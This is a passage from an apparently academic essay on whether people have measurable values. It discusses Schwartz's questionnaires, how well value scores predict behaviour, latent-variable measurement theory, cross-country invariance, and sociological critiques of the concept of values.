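Some values are also hard to measure. People who gave a high rating to one question about humility often gave lower ratings to the others, and the humility score met even a modest standard of reliability in only four groups. Scores for larger categories were much more reliable, and those for the four broad quarters of the circle were reliable in every group. But *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently in a test with 9,590 people in China.

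People's answers therefore do fit the circle, at least roughly and in most places. Someone who gives tradition a high priority, for example, probably gives stimulation a low one. Whether the average scores of different countries can be compared is a separate problem. But people's answers could form a circle even if they had little to do with how those people live.

### How well the scores predict behaviour

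Early studies mostly found only a weak link between the values people said they held and what they did. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) asked people how often they did things chosen to express each of the ten values, such as keeping traditional customs on holidays. They also asked people who knew the participants well, such as their partners. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviour that expressed them. The links were moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

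This suggests that Maya's expense claims will be hard to predict from her values, because her honesty counts towards benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz think that social norms partly hide the influence of values. Almost everyone helps a neighbour who asks, including people who don't care much about helping, so people behave similarly even when their values differ.

People may also differ too little in how much they value benevolence for their scores to predict differences in behaviour well. In the 2012 samples that used a six-point scale, the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, was 0.60 for the caring part of benevolence and 1.12 for tradition. But this can't be the whole explanation, because achievement and stimulation scores varied about equally, at 0.91 and 0.90, and of the two, only stimulation had a strong link with behaviour.

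For religion the numbers are clearer. Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle (2004), in *Values and religiosity*, combined 21 samples from 15 countries, with 8,551 people in all. The correlations between values and religiosity ranged from about 0.49 for tradition to −0.34 for hedonism. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that someone could predict from the other, so tradition scores account for about 24 per cent of the differences in religiosity. It may be easier to picture this by dividing people into halves:

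| Correlation | Variance explained | High scorers who are above average on the outcome | Low scorers who are above average on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% | 47% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.49 | 24% | 66% | 34% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% | 25% |

These percentages assume that both measures follow a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.49, about two thirds of people who score high on tradition are more religious than average, compared with one third of those who score low. This is useful for describing a population, but guesses about whether a particular person is more or less religious than average, based on her tradition score, would be wrong about one time in three.

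Even that figure somewhat overstates how well values predict behaviour, because one of the questions about tradition asks how important it is to be devout, so part of the correlation comes from asking people about religion twice. The same worry applies when researchers choose a behaviour because it expresses a value, especially when people report their own behaviour. Someone who thinks of herself as adventurous will probably rate stimulation highly and also remember having had more adventures.

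Asking other people about a person's behaviour helps with this. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) asked 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States to rate their own behaviour and a partner's. They tried to predict each behaviour from both the values that favour it and the values that oppose it. For example, whether someone argues with her boss may depend on how much she values independence compared with security, so her independence score alone might not predict it well. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* compared what people remembered doing with what they reported at the time.

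Measuring narrower values can also improve prediction. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were much more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but how much they valued their own safety made no difference. A single security score would have combined the two.

Prediction is harder when people express the same value in different ways. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* gives the example of Turkey, where people value equality as much as people elsewhere do but attach less importance to equality between men and women. A researcher who used equality scores to predict how couples in Turkey share housework would probably be wrong, even if the scores were accurate.

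### What values add to personality traits

Psychologists already used questionnaires about personality traits to predict behaviour. These traits are fairly stable patterns in how people act, think and feel, and the most common model measures five of them: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If value scores only repeated the information in trait scores, they would not improve predictions.

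*Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found links between traits and values that were consistent and made theoretical sense but generally weren't large. For instance, open people tend to value self-direction. Schwartz and colleagues reanalysed Italian data and found that this link came entirely from valuing independent thought, not independent action.

The same data, from 3,044 people who voted in Italy's 2001 election, show that values can add a good deal. Gian Vittorio Caprara and colleagues reported in 2006 that centre-left supporters gave more weight to universalism, that centre-right supporters gave more weight to security, and that values predicted votes better than traits did. But saying that equality matters is fairly close to stating a political opinion, so votes are easy for a value questionnaire to predict. In 2002, Sonia Roccas and colleagues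 compared how well traits and values predicted religiosity and how often people felt happy. They concluded that values matter more for things people can deliberately control, which would include voting and filling in expense forms.

### Experiments that try to change values

A correlation doesn't show that values cause behaviour. People might go to church because their friends go, and then come to value tradition. Researchers still often write as if values were known to cause behaviour. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, for example, refers to values that "drive behavior" but relies on a meta-analysis of how values relate to helping and harming others.

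Rokeach tried to find out by changing people's values. In the late 1960s he had students at Michigan State University rank his list of goals, and then showed some of them the average ranking at their university, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh. He told this group that the result suggested students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He then showed them that supporters of civil rights ranked equality higher, and invited them to compare their own rankings. The control group only ranked the goals.

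More than a year later, students who had gone through this *self-confrontation* still ranked equality higher than before. Some months after the session, all the students received a letter that invited them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and didn't mention the experiment. Those who had confronted their rankings responded favourably more than twice as often as the others.

Rokeach had assigned students to the groups at random, so the difference can't be due to one group having cared more about civil rights from the start. Few students are likely to have joined just to please him, since they had no obvious reason to connect the letter with him. But the session may also have embarrassed students or taught them that people they admired supported civil rights, and either could have led them to join and to rank equality higher.

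Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube also tested the method outside the classroom. In 1979 television stations in one part of Washington state broadcast their half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*, while viewers in a similar city couldn't see it. The programme encouraged people to think about how they ranked freedom, equality and a beautiful environment. When organisations working for related causes later wrote to ask for donations, people who had watched the whole programme gave more than people who hadn't seen it. This makes it less likely that the effect occurs only with students or in laboratories. However, people chose whether to watch, and those who stayed to the end may have been more generous anyway.

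Other experimenters remind people of a value without trying to change it. Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland reported in 2002 that reminding people of environmental values led them to choose greener products, but only if those values were already central to how they saw themselves. In 2009 Gregory Maio and colleagues found that reminding people of one value made them more likely to act on it and less likely to act on the opposite value, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

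These experiments belong to research on *priming*, which has a poor reputation. In the best-known failure, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed people's walking automatically and couldn't reproduce a report that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. The evidence for words connected with goals is better. Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies in 2016 and found a small average effect on behaviour, which was stronger when people cared about the goal. That fits Verplanken and Holland's result, but it supports the general pattern more than any single experiment. If the pattern is right, a reminder affects people differently depending on what they already care about, which is hard to explain if their values don't influence what they do.

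The closest thing to a direct test may be a study by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014). In three experiments with 142 undergraduates, some did exercises about why helping others is important, and others did similar exercises about whether personality can change. The exercises about helping raised benevolence scores and made students more willing to volunteer. In one experiment, the increase in benevolence scores lasted at least four weeks. The comparison group did just as much thinking and writing, so effort alone can't explain the result. But because the exercises were about helping, they may have given students a reason to volunteer without changing a general attitude.

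### Twins and long-term studies

Other researchers study where value scores come from and how long they last. Identical twins share all their genes, while other twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins answer more alike, genes are probably part of the reason. A simple estimate of the genetic share doubles the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins' scores correlated at 0.35 and other twins' at 0.20, the estimate would be

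2 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.30,

or 30 per cent of the variation.

Julie Schermer and colleagues gave the portrait questionnaire to Australian twins in 2008 and estimated that genes accounted for roughly a tenth to two fifths of the variation in scores, depending on the value. Most of the rest came from influences that twins don't share, including measurement error. These estimates assume that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If that is roughly true, something lasting about people affects their answers, so they can't be making them all up on the spot. But a score may have genetic causes without having any effects of its own. Genes might make someone cautious, and her caution might then lead to both a high score for security and a large savings account.

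Long-term studies also count against the idea that people invent all their answers. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that those who gave a value a higher priority than other people did mostly continued to do so. People might repeat their answers just because they have a fixed picture of themselves. But *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's descriptions of a person's values were as stable over three years as the person's own. A fixed self-image can't explain the stability of those descriptions, although the people who gave them may also have had a fixed picture of the person.

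Values change when people's lives change. According to *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026), when one value becomes more important to a person, its neighbours on the circle usually do too, and opposing values may become less important.

It is hard to tell whether circumstances change people's values or people choose circumstances that suit their values. In a 2014 study, Anat Bardi and colleagues compared new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation soon after they entered it. So values don't just reflect what a job or course has taught people. Something earlier could still account for both the values and the choice of job, for example growing up in a police family. Only the migrants' values clearly moved further towards those of their new surroundings, perhaps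 because so much of their lives had changed.

Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues measured the values of people of Finnish descent before and after they migrated from Russia to Finland. After the move, universalism and security became more important to the migrants, and power and achievement became less important. Some of these changes had reversed two years after the move. This is evidence that large events can affect values, but the migrants' income, friends and language changed at the same time, so we can't learn much from it about the effects of values themselves.

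With repeated measurements, researchers can also check whether values predict later behaviour or behaviour predicts later values. *Reciprocal relations across time between basic values and value-expressive behaviors*, by Vecchione, Döring and colleagues, tested this in children over six months and found that each predicted the other. A child who begins to help in class may come to care more about helping, and then help more. The finding doesn't fit the simplest account, in which values come first and behaviour follows, but something else, such as a new teacher, could have changed both at different speeds.

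### A cause or a summary

Suppose Maya pads her expense claims until her employer starts checking every receipt. If "Maya values honesty" only summarises how often she acts honestly, she now values honesty more. But if it refers to something that helps cause her behaviour, the checks may not have changed it, and she may pad her claims again once the checking stops.

An experimenter who thinks values cause behaviour should also be able to explain how. *How do values affect behavior?* (2021) groups the possible mechanisms under accessibility, interpretation and control. Honesty may not have come to Maya's mind as she filled in the form. Or she may have thought about honesty but seen claiming for the dinner as a perk, not a lie. Or she may have known it was a lie and given in to temptation. If she only needed reminding, a sentence about honesty at the top of the form should reduce false claims.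 If she saw the dinner as a perk, the sentence wouldn't help unless it also explained that claiming for uneaten meals is lying.

To test whether a value causes behaviour or only summarises it, an experimenter could adapt Arieli's exercises to honesty and assign people to them at random. A second group would do exercises on something else, and a third would only hear that the researchers hope people will be honest. Weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated study, everyone would roll a die in private and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but if everyone in a group reported honestly, about a sixth of the group's reports should be sixes.

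If the exercises raised people's scores but all three groups reported the same number of extra sixes, the exercises would have changed what people say about honesty without changing how honest they are. If the first group reported fewer extra sixes than both of the others, knowing what the researchers wanted couldn't explain the difference. The case for a general attitude would be stronger still if the same people became more honest with their friends, since the exercises never mentioned honesty with friends.

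## What a score on a value questionnaire refers to

Suppose the exercises on honesty raised people's questionnaire scores and also made them report fewer false sixes. Something about those people would have changed, but the score might not measure it. A score is a sum or an average of answers. Psychologists disagree about whether it estimates an attitude that produced the answers or is just a convenient summary of them.

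### The standard model

When researchers analyse value questionnaires, they usually assume that an unobserved quantity, a *latent variable*, explains why people who agree with one question about a value tend to agree with the others. In the simplest model,

answer = intercept + loading × latent variable + error.

Suppose Maya rates how important it is to her to fill in forms truthfully, on a scale from 1 to 6. The latent variable is how much she values honesty, say 4. The loading is how far the expected answer rises when the latent variable rises by one. The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose latent variable is zero, so it is higher for statements that nearly everyone endorses. The error covers everything else that affects this one answer, such as a bad mood or a hatred of forms. If the intercept is 1, the loading 0.8 and the error −0.2, Maya's answer is

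1 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 4.

People's answers could contradict the model. If it is correct, then among people who value honesty equally, the answer to one question should give no information about the answer to another. When all the variables are on a standard scale, the correlation between two questions should therefore equal the product of their loadings. For example, if four questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first two should correlate at 0.56 and the last two at 0.30, while the first and third should correlate at 0.48 and the second and fourth at 0.35. Both 0.56 × 0.30 and 0.48 × 0.35 equal 0.168, and researchers can check for this equality in real correlations without knowing the loadings.

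### What the model commits its users to

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that psychologists who use this model in the usual way are committed to realism about the latent variable. In the model, answers depend on the attribute, which makes sense only if the attribute exists before anyone answers.

The model also allows for mistakes. If Maya's total is higher than Ana's, a psychologist will conclude that Maya values honesty more, but under the model, there is some probability that Ana does. The psychologist can be wrong only if there is a fact about which of them values it more. Similarly, in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, Maul (2013) thinks the worry that a way of asking can distort the answers makes sense only if researchers take a realist view of measurement.

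The main rival is the *operational* reading, which holds that the latent variable is just the score. Borsboom and colleagues object that each set of questions would then define its own attribute. Questions 1 and 2 would measure one thing and questions 2 and 3 another. Psychologists routinely test the hypothesis that all three questions measure the same thing, but on this reading nobody could state it. Some computerised tests also give different people different questions to measure the same attribute.

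This argument is about what the model implies, and the model could be false. A good fit doesn't prove that the attribute exists. In 1978 Robert Wood showed that if people toss coins and a researcher treats the results as answers to a test, the results fit a standard latent variable model perfectly, even though no ability determines how the coins land. Correlations also don't show what kind of thing the attribute is. A model in which people differ by degrees on five dimensions fits the correlations between their answers exactly as well as one that sorts them into six types.

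Sijtsma (2006), in *Psychometrics in Psychological Research*, disagreed with Borsboom and described latent variables as summaries of interesting properties of the data. Someone who holds this view can still define error as the difference between Maya's score on three questions and the score she would get on three hundred. But they then have to say which three hundred questions count as questions about honesty. If they include a question because honest people tend to agree with it, they are again treating honesty as an attribute of people rather than a summary of the data.

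### Differences between people and causes within a person

Even if the latent variable is real, it may not be something inside Maya that makes her answer as she does. Borsboom and colleagues think the standard model supports the claim that differences between people in an attribute cause differences in their answers. But they say it doesn't support the claim that one person's position on the attribute causes her own answers, because researchers fit the model to data from many people at a single time.

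In their example, Einstein has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. A full account would mention perception, memory and insight, but intelligence would not be a further step in the process. "Intelligence" accounts for the difference between Einstein and people who can't continue the series.

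Valuing honesty may be different, because one step in Maya's thinking could be that a claim would be dishonest and that this matters. But the model is not evidence that she thinks this way. Ana might give the same answers because she fears being caught, or because her parents would have been ashamed of her.

The pattern of differences between people can also be quite unlike the pattern of changes within any one person. For example, people who keep their promises may also tend to file accurate claims. But Ana may file her least accurate claims in the weeks when she keeps the most promises, because she has no time left to check her claims. Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated a population in which people's answers varied over time in different ways, with one latent variable for some people and two or more for others. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the differences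 between people very well.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, adds that a position on a latent variable is only a position relative to other people. If the variable follows a bell curve and Maya is one standard deviation above average, about 84 per cent of the population are below her. She could fall to the average because she came to care less about honesty, or because everyone else came to care more. Borsboom argues only that the model doesn't rule out this purely comparative reading, which he doesn't find sensible for most of what psychologists want to know.

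This is awkward for value research, because a person's value is an attitude of hers and shouldn't depend on who else is alive. Borsboom and colleagues recommend checking whether the same structure appears in one person's answers over time. They expect this to work for moods and perhaps for some attitudes. It won't work for very stable attributes, because nearly all the variation in the person's answers will be error, and they say that such attributes shouldn't be used to explain what an individual does. That seems too strict for values. A stable value can still affect what a person does, just as a wall can hold up a roof without changing. But its stability makes those effects harder to observe, so researchers would have to try to change the value.

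### An index, a network or a summary

The standard model is called *reflective*, because the answers reflect the attribute. In a *formative* model, the attribute depends on the measures used to build it. For example, researchers often build an index of socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves someone's status rather than resulting from an improvement in it.

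In a *network* model, particular attitudes affect one another directly and have no common cause. Filing accurate claims might lead Maya to think of herself as honest, which might then make her uncomfortable about lying to a friend.

To see how these accounts differ, suppose Maya answers 3 to a question about expenses, 4 to one about friends and 5 to one about promises, for an average of 4. She then learns how much trouble false expense claims have caused her firm's accountant, and her answer about expenses rises to 6. Assume that the news has no direct effect on her other answers or on any general attitude to honesty.

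| Account | Her other answers | How much she values honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | Stay at 4 and 5 | No change, so the new average of 5 is misleading |
| Formative | Stay at 4 and 5, unless something else links them to the first | Rises from 4 to 5, if the index is the average |
| Network | Change if her view of expenses affects them | May change, as the attitudes settle into a new pattern |
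| Operational | No prediction | The score rises from 4 to 5, and there is nothing else to ask about |

Her other answers could therefore be evidence for a network, but it is hard to find news that affects only one attitude. If all three answers rose, the accountant's troubles might have made Maya care more about honesty in general, as a reflective model allows. Large events, such as moving to a new country or having a baby, are even less useful because they could affect several values at once.

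Guyon (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* that formative models can't measure psychological attributes. On his view, a psychological attribute must affect what a person says or does, whereas the items in an index only make up its score. If the researcher decides what goes into the index, it also has no error term, because there is no true value for the score to differ from. An employer could still use an index of honest habits to predict theft, but the index wouldn't explain why an employee had those habits.

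The network account is more compatible with the existence of values. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* (Guyon, Falissard and Kop, 2017) points out that supporters of the account describe an attribute both as a network and as a stable state into which the network settles. If the attribute is the stable state, and that state isn't reducible to the network's parts, then mapping the links between the parts doesn't measure it. The paper therefore defends using latent variables to study the stable state, and suggests combining latent variable models with network models. A functionalist could accept this. If Maya's attitudes to expenses, friends and promises support one another for twenty years, she has something lasting and general that affects what she does, even though it has no single cause.

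### Comparing two countries

Surveys often report that people in one country value something more than people in another. This assumes that the questions work the same way in both places, a property psychologists call *measurement invariance*.

Suppose people in two countries value honesty equally, with a latent mean of 3 in each. A question has a loading of 1 in both countries, but its intercept is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, perhaps because the translator chose a weaker word for "important". Errors average out to zero, so the average answers are:

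First country: 0 + 1 × 3 = 3

Second country: 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 3.5

A newspaper could report that the second country values honesty more, and a larger survey would only make the mistake look more certain.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three levels of invariance. *Configural* invariance means that the same questions go with the same values in every country. *Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings, and allows researchers to compare how strongly a value is related to something else, such as age. *Scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare averages.

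Detecting the problem in the example takes more than one question. With three questions, a researcher might find that the countries' averages differ by half a point on one and are the same on the other two, which suggests a problem with the first. But if all three intercepts were half a point higher in the second country, the answers would look the same as if people there really valued honesty more. Passing the test therefore shows that the difference between countries is consistent across the questions, but all of them could be off by the same amount.

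The results for value surveys are mixed. The European Social Survey uses a 21-question version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Researchers who tested it could distinguish only seven values, and found metric but not scalar invariance for those seven, so comparisons of national averages may not mean much. Longer questionnaires do better. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) compared the short version with a 40-question version in Germany and Poland, and the longer one reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation. Longer questionnaires do better partly because many researchers accept *partial* invariance, which requires equal loadings and intercepts for only two questions per value, and a longer questionnaire is more likely to include two such questions.

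An earlier test in eight countries found scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 narrower values. Cieciuch and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries, as long as the differences average out to zero. All 19 values passed, but only because the standard was looser. That standard is reasonable if two countries' scores differ by a whole point, but less so if they differ by a fifth of a point. The samples were also small, with 201 to 547 people per country, and mostly women.

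A recent review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reports partial scalar invariance for three of the four broad groups of values in the 21-question version. The exception is openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation. The review advises against comparing countries' averages on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the most common measure of moral values.

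If a questionnaire fails these tests, it doesn't follow that people lack values. In the example, people in both countries valued honesty equally. A question can misrepresent how much they value it only if there is a real amount to misrepresent.

### Whether values come in amounts

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that nobody has shown psychological attributes to be quantities. Lengths are quantities because they add up. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Whether anything similar is true of valuing honesty is an empirical question, and Michell complains that psychologists assume it is when they assign numbers. Maya might value honesty more than Ana without there being any fact about *how much* more.

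Unequal steps between ratings can affect results. Suppose two people in one group answer 1 and 6, and two people in another both answer 4. The averages are 3.5 and 4, so the second group seems to value honesty more. But if the step from 5 to 6 is four times as large as the others, the 6 should be a 9, and the first group's average is 5, which is higher than the second group's. Both sets of numbers put the three answers in the same order, so a researcher can't tell from the ratings which set is right.

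Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, accept Michell's idea of what a quantity is and try to meet his demand. They ask people which of two differences in feeling is larger, rather than asking for numbers, and estimate the intensities from many such judgements. Distances have to obey rules that these judgements could break. For instance, if the gap from A to B is larger than that from D to E, and the gap from B to C is larger than that from E to F, then the gap from A to C must be larger than that from D to F. Reisenzein and Junge report that their intensity estimates appear to satisfy the main requirements for measuring distances.

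Their results are about feelings at a particular moment, and they explicitly set aside lasting dispositions. A researcher could ask Maya questions such as whether honesty outranks wealth by more than kindness outranks fame, and check whether her answers are consistent. Consistent answers would only establish the distances between Maya's own values, and comparing those distances with Ana's would take a further argument.

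A realist about values can concede much of this. Borsboom himself says that latent variables represent intervals at best, and that an ordering is usually more realistic. If he is right, researchers should be wary of averages and of the equation with its loadings, but people could still have values. Michell's objection is serious against claims such as "honesty matters 20 per cent more to the Danes", but much weaker against claims such as "honesty matters more to Maya than it used to".

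### What the wording can predict

*Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) raises a different doubt. It reviews studies in which a computer program calculated how similar a questionnaire's questions were in meaning and used this to predict how people's answers would be related. For a widely used leadership questionnaire, the program predicted roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the pattern. It used the English questions, although the people had answered in Norwegian. In another study, someone's first four or five answers were enough to predict the next 40 fairly precisely.

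Arnulf and colleagues illustrate the method with statements about a garden. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the program gives "The lawn is wet" a similarity of 0.80 to "It is raining", 0.73 to "It is snowing" and 0.44 to "The sun is shining". A survey of gardeners would probably find the same order, but nobody would need one to learn it. They conclude that psychologists often study how people represent things in language and mistake this for studying the things themselves.

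If this applies to values, part of Schwartz's circle may follow from the meanings of words. Someone who says that preserving customs is important is unlikely to add that she is always looking for novelty, and a program could predict that from the wording alone. However, none of the questionnaires Arnulf and colleagues list is a value questionnaire. They cover subjects such as leadership, job satisfaction, personality, mental health and near-death experiences. Someone could run Schwartz's 57 questions through such a program and compare the resulting map with the one from people's answers. The comparison would be most informative where the theory predicts a conflict that isn't obvious from the words, such as the one between achievement and benevolence.

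A close match would make the circle weaker evidence for anything inside people, but it wouldn't be evidence that people lack values. If two questions both ask about caring for nature, someone who cares about nature should agree with both. The program can predict which answers go together but, as Arnulf and colleagues concede, not the level of agreement a person will start from. The wording of the questions also can't explain why Maya rates honesty higher than Ana does, why identical twins give more similar answers than other twins, or why students who had confronted their own rankings responded more often to a civil rights organisation's letter.

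### The 2025 critique

*Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (Uher, Arnulf and colleagues, 2025) includes several of these objections. The title plays on "questionable research practices", such as reanalysing data until something looks significant, which many psychologists blame for the failure of so many published results to replicate. Uher, Arnulf and colleagues think a more basic problem is how psychologists understand measurement. They object that rating scales don't establish quantities, that researchers confuse what they study with the sentences they use to describe it, and that findings about samples don't carry over to individuals.

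A researcher who has only questionnaires runs a real risk of confusing beliefs with sentences about beliefs. The risk is smaller when the scores agree with a partner's description of the person or with whether she gives money. The complaint about samples is harder to answer, and Borsboom and colleagues had already made essentially the same one in 2003. They concluded that anyone who wants to know what happens in a person has to study that person, but not that psychologists should give up latent variables.

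For Maya, this would mean asking her the same questions about expenses, friends and promises every week for a year or two, and recording what she did as well as what she said. If her answers and conduct rose and fell together, that would be evidence that she has a general attitude, whatever the pattern in other people. If they hardly changed, the researcher would learn that she is steady, but would still need to find something that changes how much she cares about honesty in one part of her life and see whether the other parts change too.

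## The sociological case for dropping the concept of values

In the 1950s, many sociologists took it for granted that people have general values and that the members of a society mostly share them, so few would have thought it necessary to question Maya every week for a year. Some later sociologists think their field would do better without the concept of values.

### Parsons and the control of conduct

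Talcott Parsons, the leading American social theorist of that period, argued that people with different aims avoid constant conflict because shared values guide them. He called values the "topmost controlling components" of a social system. As Martin and Lembo describe his theory, values are too abstract to settle what anyone should do on a particular day, so they have to become more concrete in stages. Institutions attach duties to particular jobs, and people absorb the values until they are part of their personalities. In a society that prizes health, for example, hospitals have rules for doctors, and a doctor who has absorbed the value wants to follow them. On this view, people do more or less what they ought to, apart from troublemakers and periods of rapid change.

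Parsons repeatedly cited the professions as proof that people can act from something other than self-interest. A doctor knows far more than her patients and could exploit them, but she professes to put their welfare first. He used the contrast between interested and disinterested conduct to divide up the social sciences, assigning the first to economics and the second to sociology. He also believed that without agreement on values, people could never agree on why some of them should have better lives than others. Martin and Lembo object that he took professionals' flattering descriptions of themselves at face value.

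Before Parsons, many American sociologists had used "value" for something concrete. W. I. Thomas and Florian Znaniecki, in their study of Polish peasants (1918), defined a value as an object that has a meaning for people, so Juliet would be a value to Romeo. After Parsons, the word meant abstract beliefs. Max Weber, whose work Parsons claimed to be bringing to America, had never been comfortable with the word. In his notes on the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, he suggested replacing "values" with another term wherever Rickert used it, but he left a blank for the new term.

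### The cannibal and the missing clause

Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value in a book that was part of Parsons's project. Sociologists usually quote only the phrase "conception of the desirable" from his definition. Martin and Lembo imagine a man who knows that he has a persistent craving for raw human flesh. If we take the phrase literally, he acts on a value when he eats a neighbour. Requiring values to be shared doesn't help much, because a widespread liking for pizza would then count as a value.

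Kluckhohn had seen the problem, and added that a value is a preference which is "felt and/or considered to be justified". Under this clause, the man's craving is merely a desire if he is ashamed of it or regards it as a matter of taste. If he believed that eating his enemies was a sacred duty, it could be a value, though an appalling one. Most people who like pizza don't think their liking needs a justification, whereas supporters of equal rights usually think they could defend them. Martin and Lembo searched for sociologists who had cited Kluckhohn for the phrase since 1990, and none of the nine publications they list mentions the clause about justification.

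But they don't want sociologists to restore it. In their view, the clause shows that the concept depends on giving reasons, a skill that people learn and that some practice much more than others. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Jane Collier studied a Spanish village where people explained what they did with a shrug or an appeal to tradition. When she returned in the 1980s, young adults felt they had to account for their actions as decisions based on principles. Other studies have found that middle-class parents spend a lot of time explaining their reasons to their children. C. Wright Mills had argued in 1940 that people offer different motives for the same act depending on the company they are in. So a researcher who looks for values by asking people to justify themselves may find the most values in the people who are best at explaining themselves in interviews.

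This is a good reason to distrust interviews, but Kluckhohn's wording, "felt *and/or* considered", allows for people who can't explain themselves. Someone who can't give reasons may still feel that cheating a neighbour is wrong and expect others to feel the same.

### A drought in New Mexico

From 1949 to 1955, Kluckhohn's colleagues compared the values of five communities that lived near one another in New Mexico. Evon Vogt and John Roberts described in 1956 how each had responded to a severe drought. The Zuni and the Navajo held more ceremonies, the Mormons prayed, and the Spanish-Americans did nothing. The Texans wanted to seed the clouds and asked the governor for money. Vogt and Roberts concluded that each community had responded according to its values.

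The sociologist Amos Hawley (1976), in *Value as a Sociological Concept*, made fun of this conclusion. He found no explanation of what a value was or how it differed from the rest of a culture. In his view, the researchers had identified each community's values by intuition, simply declared that those values caused the behaviour, and ignored history, as if values came from nowhere. He also complained that sociologists recognise only good values, although many people approve of killing political dissidents. Kluckhohn's clause deals with this complaint, because people who approve of the killing presumably consider it justified.

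Hawley recommended that sociologists study behaviour and leave values to the humanities, but this doesn't follow from his criticism of Vogt and Roberts. Economists who treat preferences as states of mind can answer him as they answer behaviourists, by saying that a science may refer to things nobody observes if it has independent evidence of them. In the case of the drought, he complained that there was no such evidence.

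Ann Swidler's *Culture in Action* (1986) had more influence, partly because it offered a replacement for values. Swidler argued that culture gives people a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles from which they build ways of acting, rather than the ultimate ends they act for. For example, a teenager in a poor neighbourhood may want a professional career as much as a lawyer's son does, but not know how to talk at an interview or whom to ask for advice. If he doesn't pursue the career, that doesn't show he values success less.

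Swidler accepted that ideas can guide people directly in "unsettled" periods, when people are working out new ways to live. But she thought that even then, circumstances decide which competing ideologies survive. *Culture and Cognition*, a 1997 review of the field, reported that the older view of culture as values had "succumbed" to a view of culture as resources that people use strategically.

A tool kit explains what people can do, but it explains less about why they do one thing rather than another. Maya, for example, knows how to fill in an honest expense form and how to pad one. The sociologist Stephen Vaisey complained that if culture supplies only tools, it can't help explain what people are trying to achieve with them.

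### Elevation and submergence

By the 2010s some sociologists wanted values back. Orlando Patterson (2014), in *Making Sense of Culture*, considered it untenable to have thrown them out along with the rest of Parsons's system. He distinguished the values people *espouse*, usually in public, from the *experiential* values that drive their behaviour automatically. Martin and Lembo think this distinction destroys the concept it was meant to save. In outline, they argue:

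1. People's values are either the principles they profess or whatever drives their conduct.
2. If values are the principles people profess, they do little to explain conduct.
3. If values are whatever drives conduct, it is empty to say that values cause conduct.
4. So either way, sociologists don't explain conduct by citing values.

The landowners who praised honesty to Gunnar Myrdal and boasted of cheating Black people illustrate the second step. Sociologists can respond by making values more abstract, which Martin and Lembo call *elevation*. Steven Hitlin, for instance, describes values as "bright lights" that guide people without compelling them. Others say that situations often outweigh values, or that values conflict, so nobody can act on all of them. Martin and Lembo compare such values to proverbs. Either "look before you leap" or "he who hesitates is lost" will fit whatever someone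 does, as long as we ignore the proverb that doesn't. They add that people seldom seem to appeal to abstract values unless a researcher asks them to.

The other response, *submergence*, places values deep inside a person as the source of her behaviour. If "value" means anything that leads someone to act as she tends to, then a leech that moves towards skin has values, and so does a rock that rolls downhill. Martin and Lembo think researchers who take this approach find values wherever they need them. In one study, young Black men who were out of work and out of school professed more mainstream values than those who were working or in school. But they were twice as likely to agree that they liked to take risks, and the researcher treated this as a difference in values.

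Martin and Lembo make the same charge against Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires. Researchers may find that people who say they resemble someone who seeks adventure do more adventurous things. Martin and Lembo think this shows only that people who are the sort to do something tend to do it, which psychologists already call personality. They also find it odd that the questionnaires count pleasure and wealth as values, because sociologists had taken up the concept to show that people care about more than their own gain. Loving excitement also differs from valuing equality in how people respond to those who don't share it. Someone who loves excitement can happily accept that her sister prefers a quiet life, while someone who values equality will object to people who don't.

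### Whether the dilemma holds

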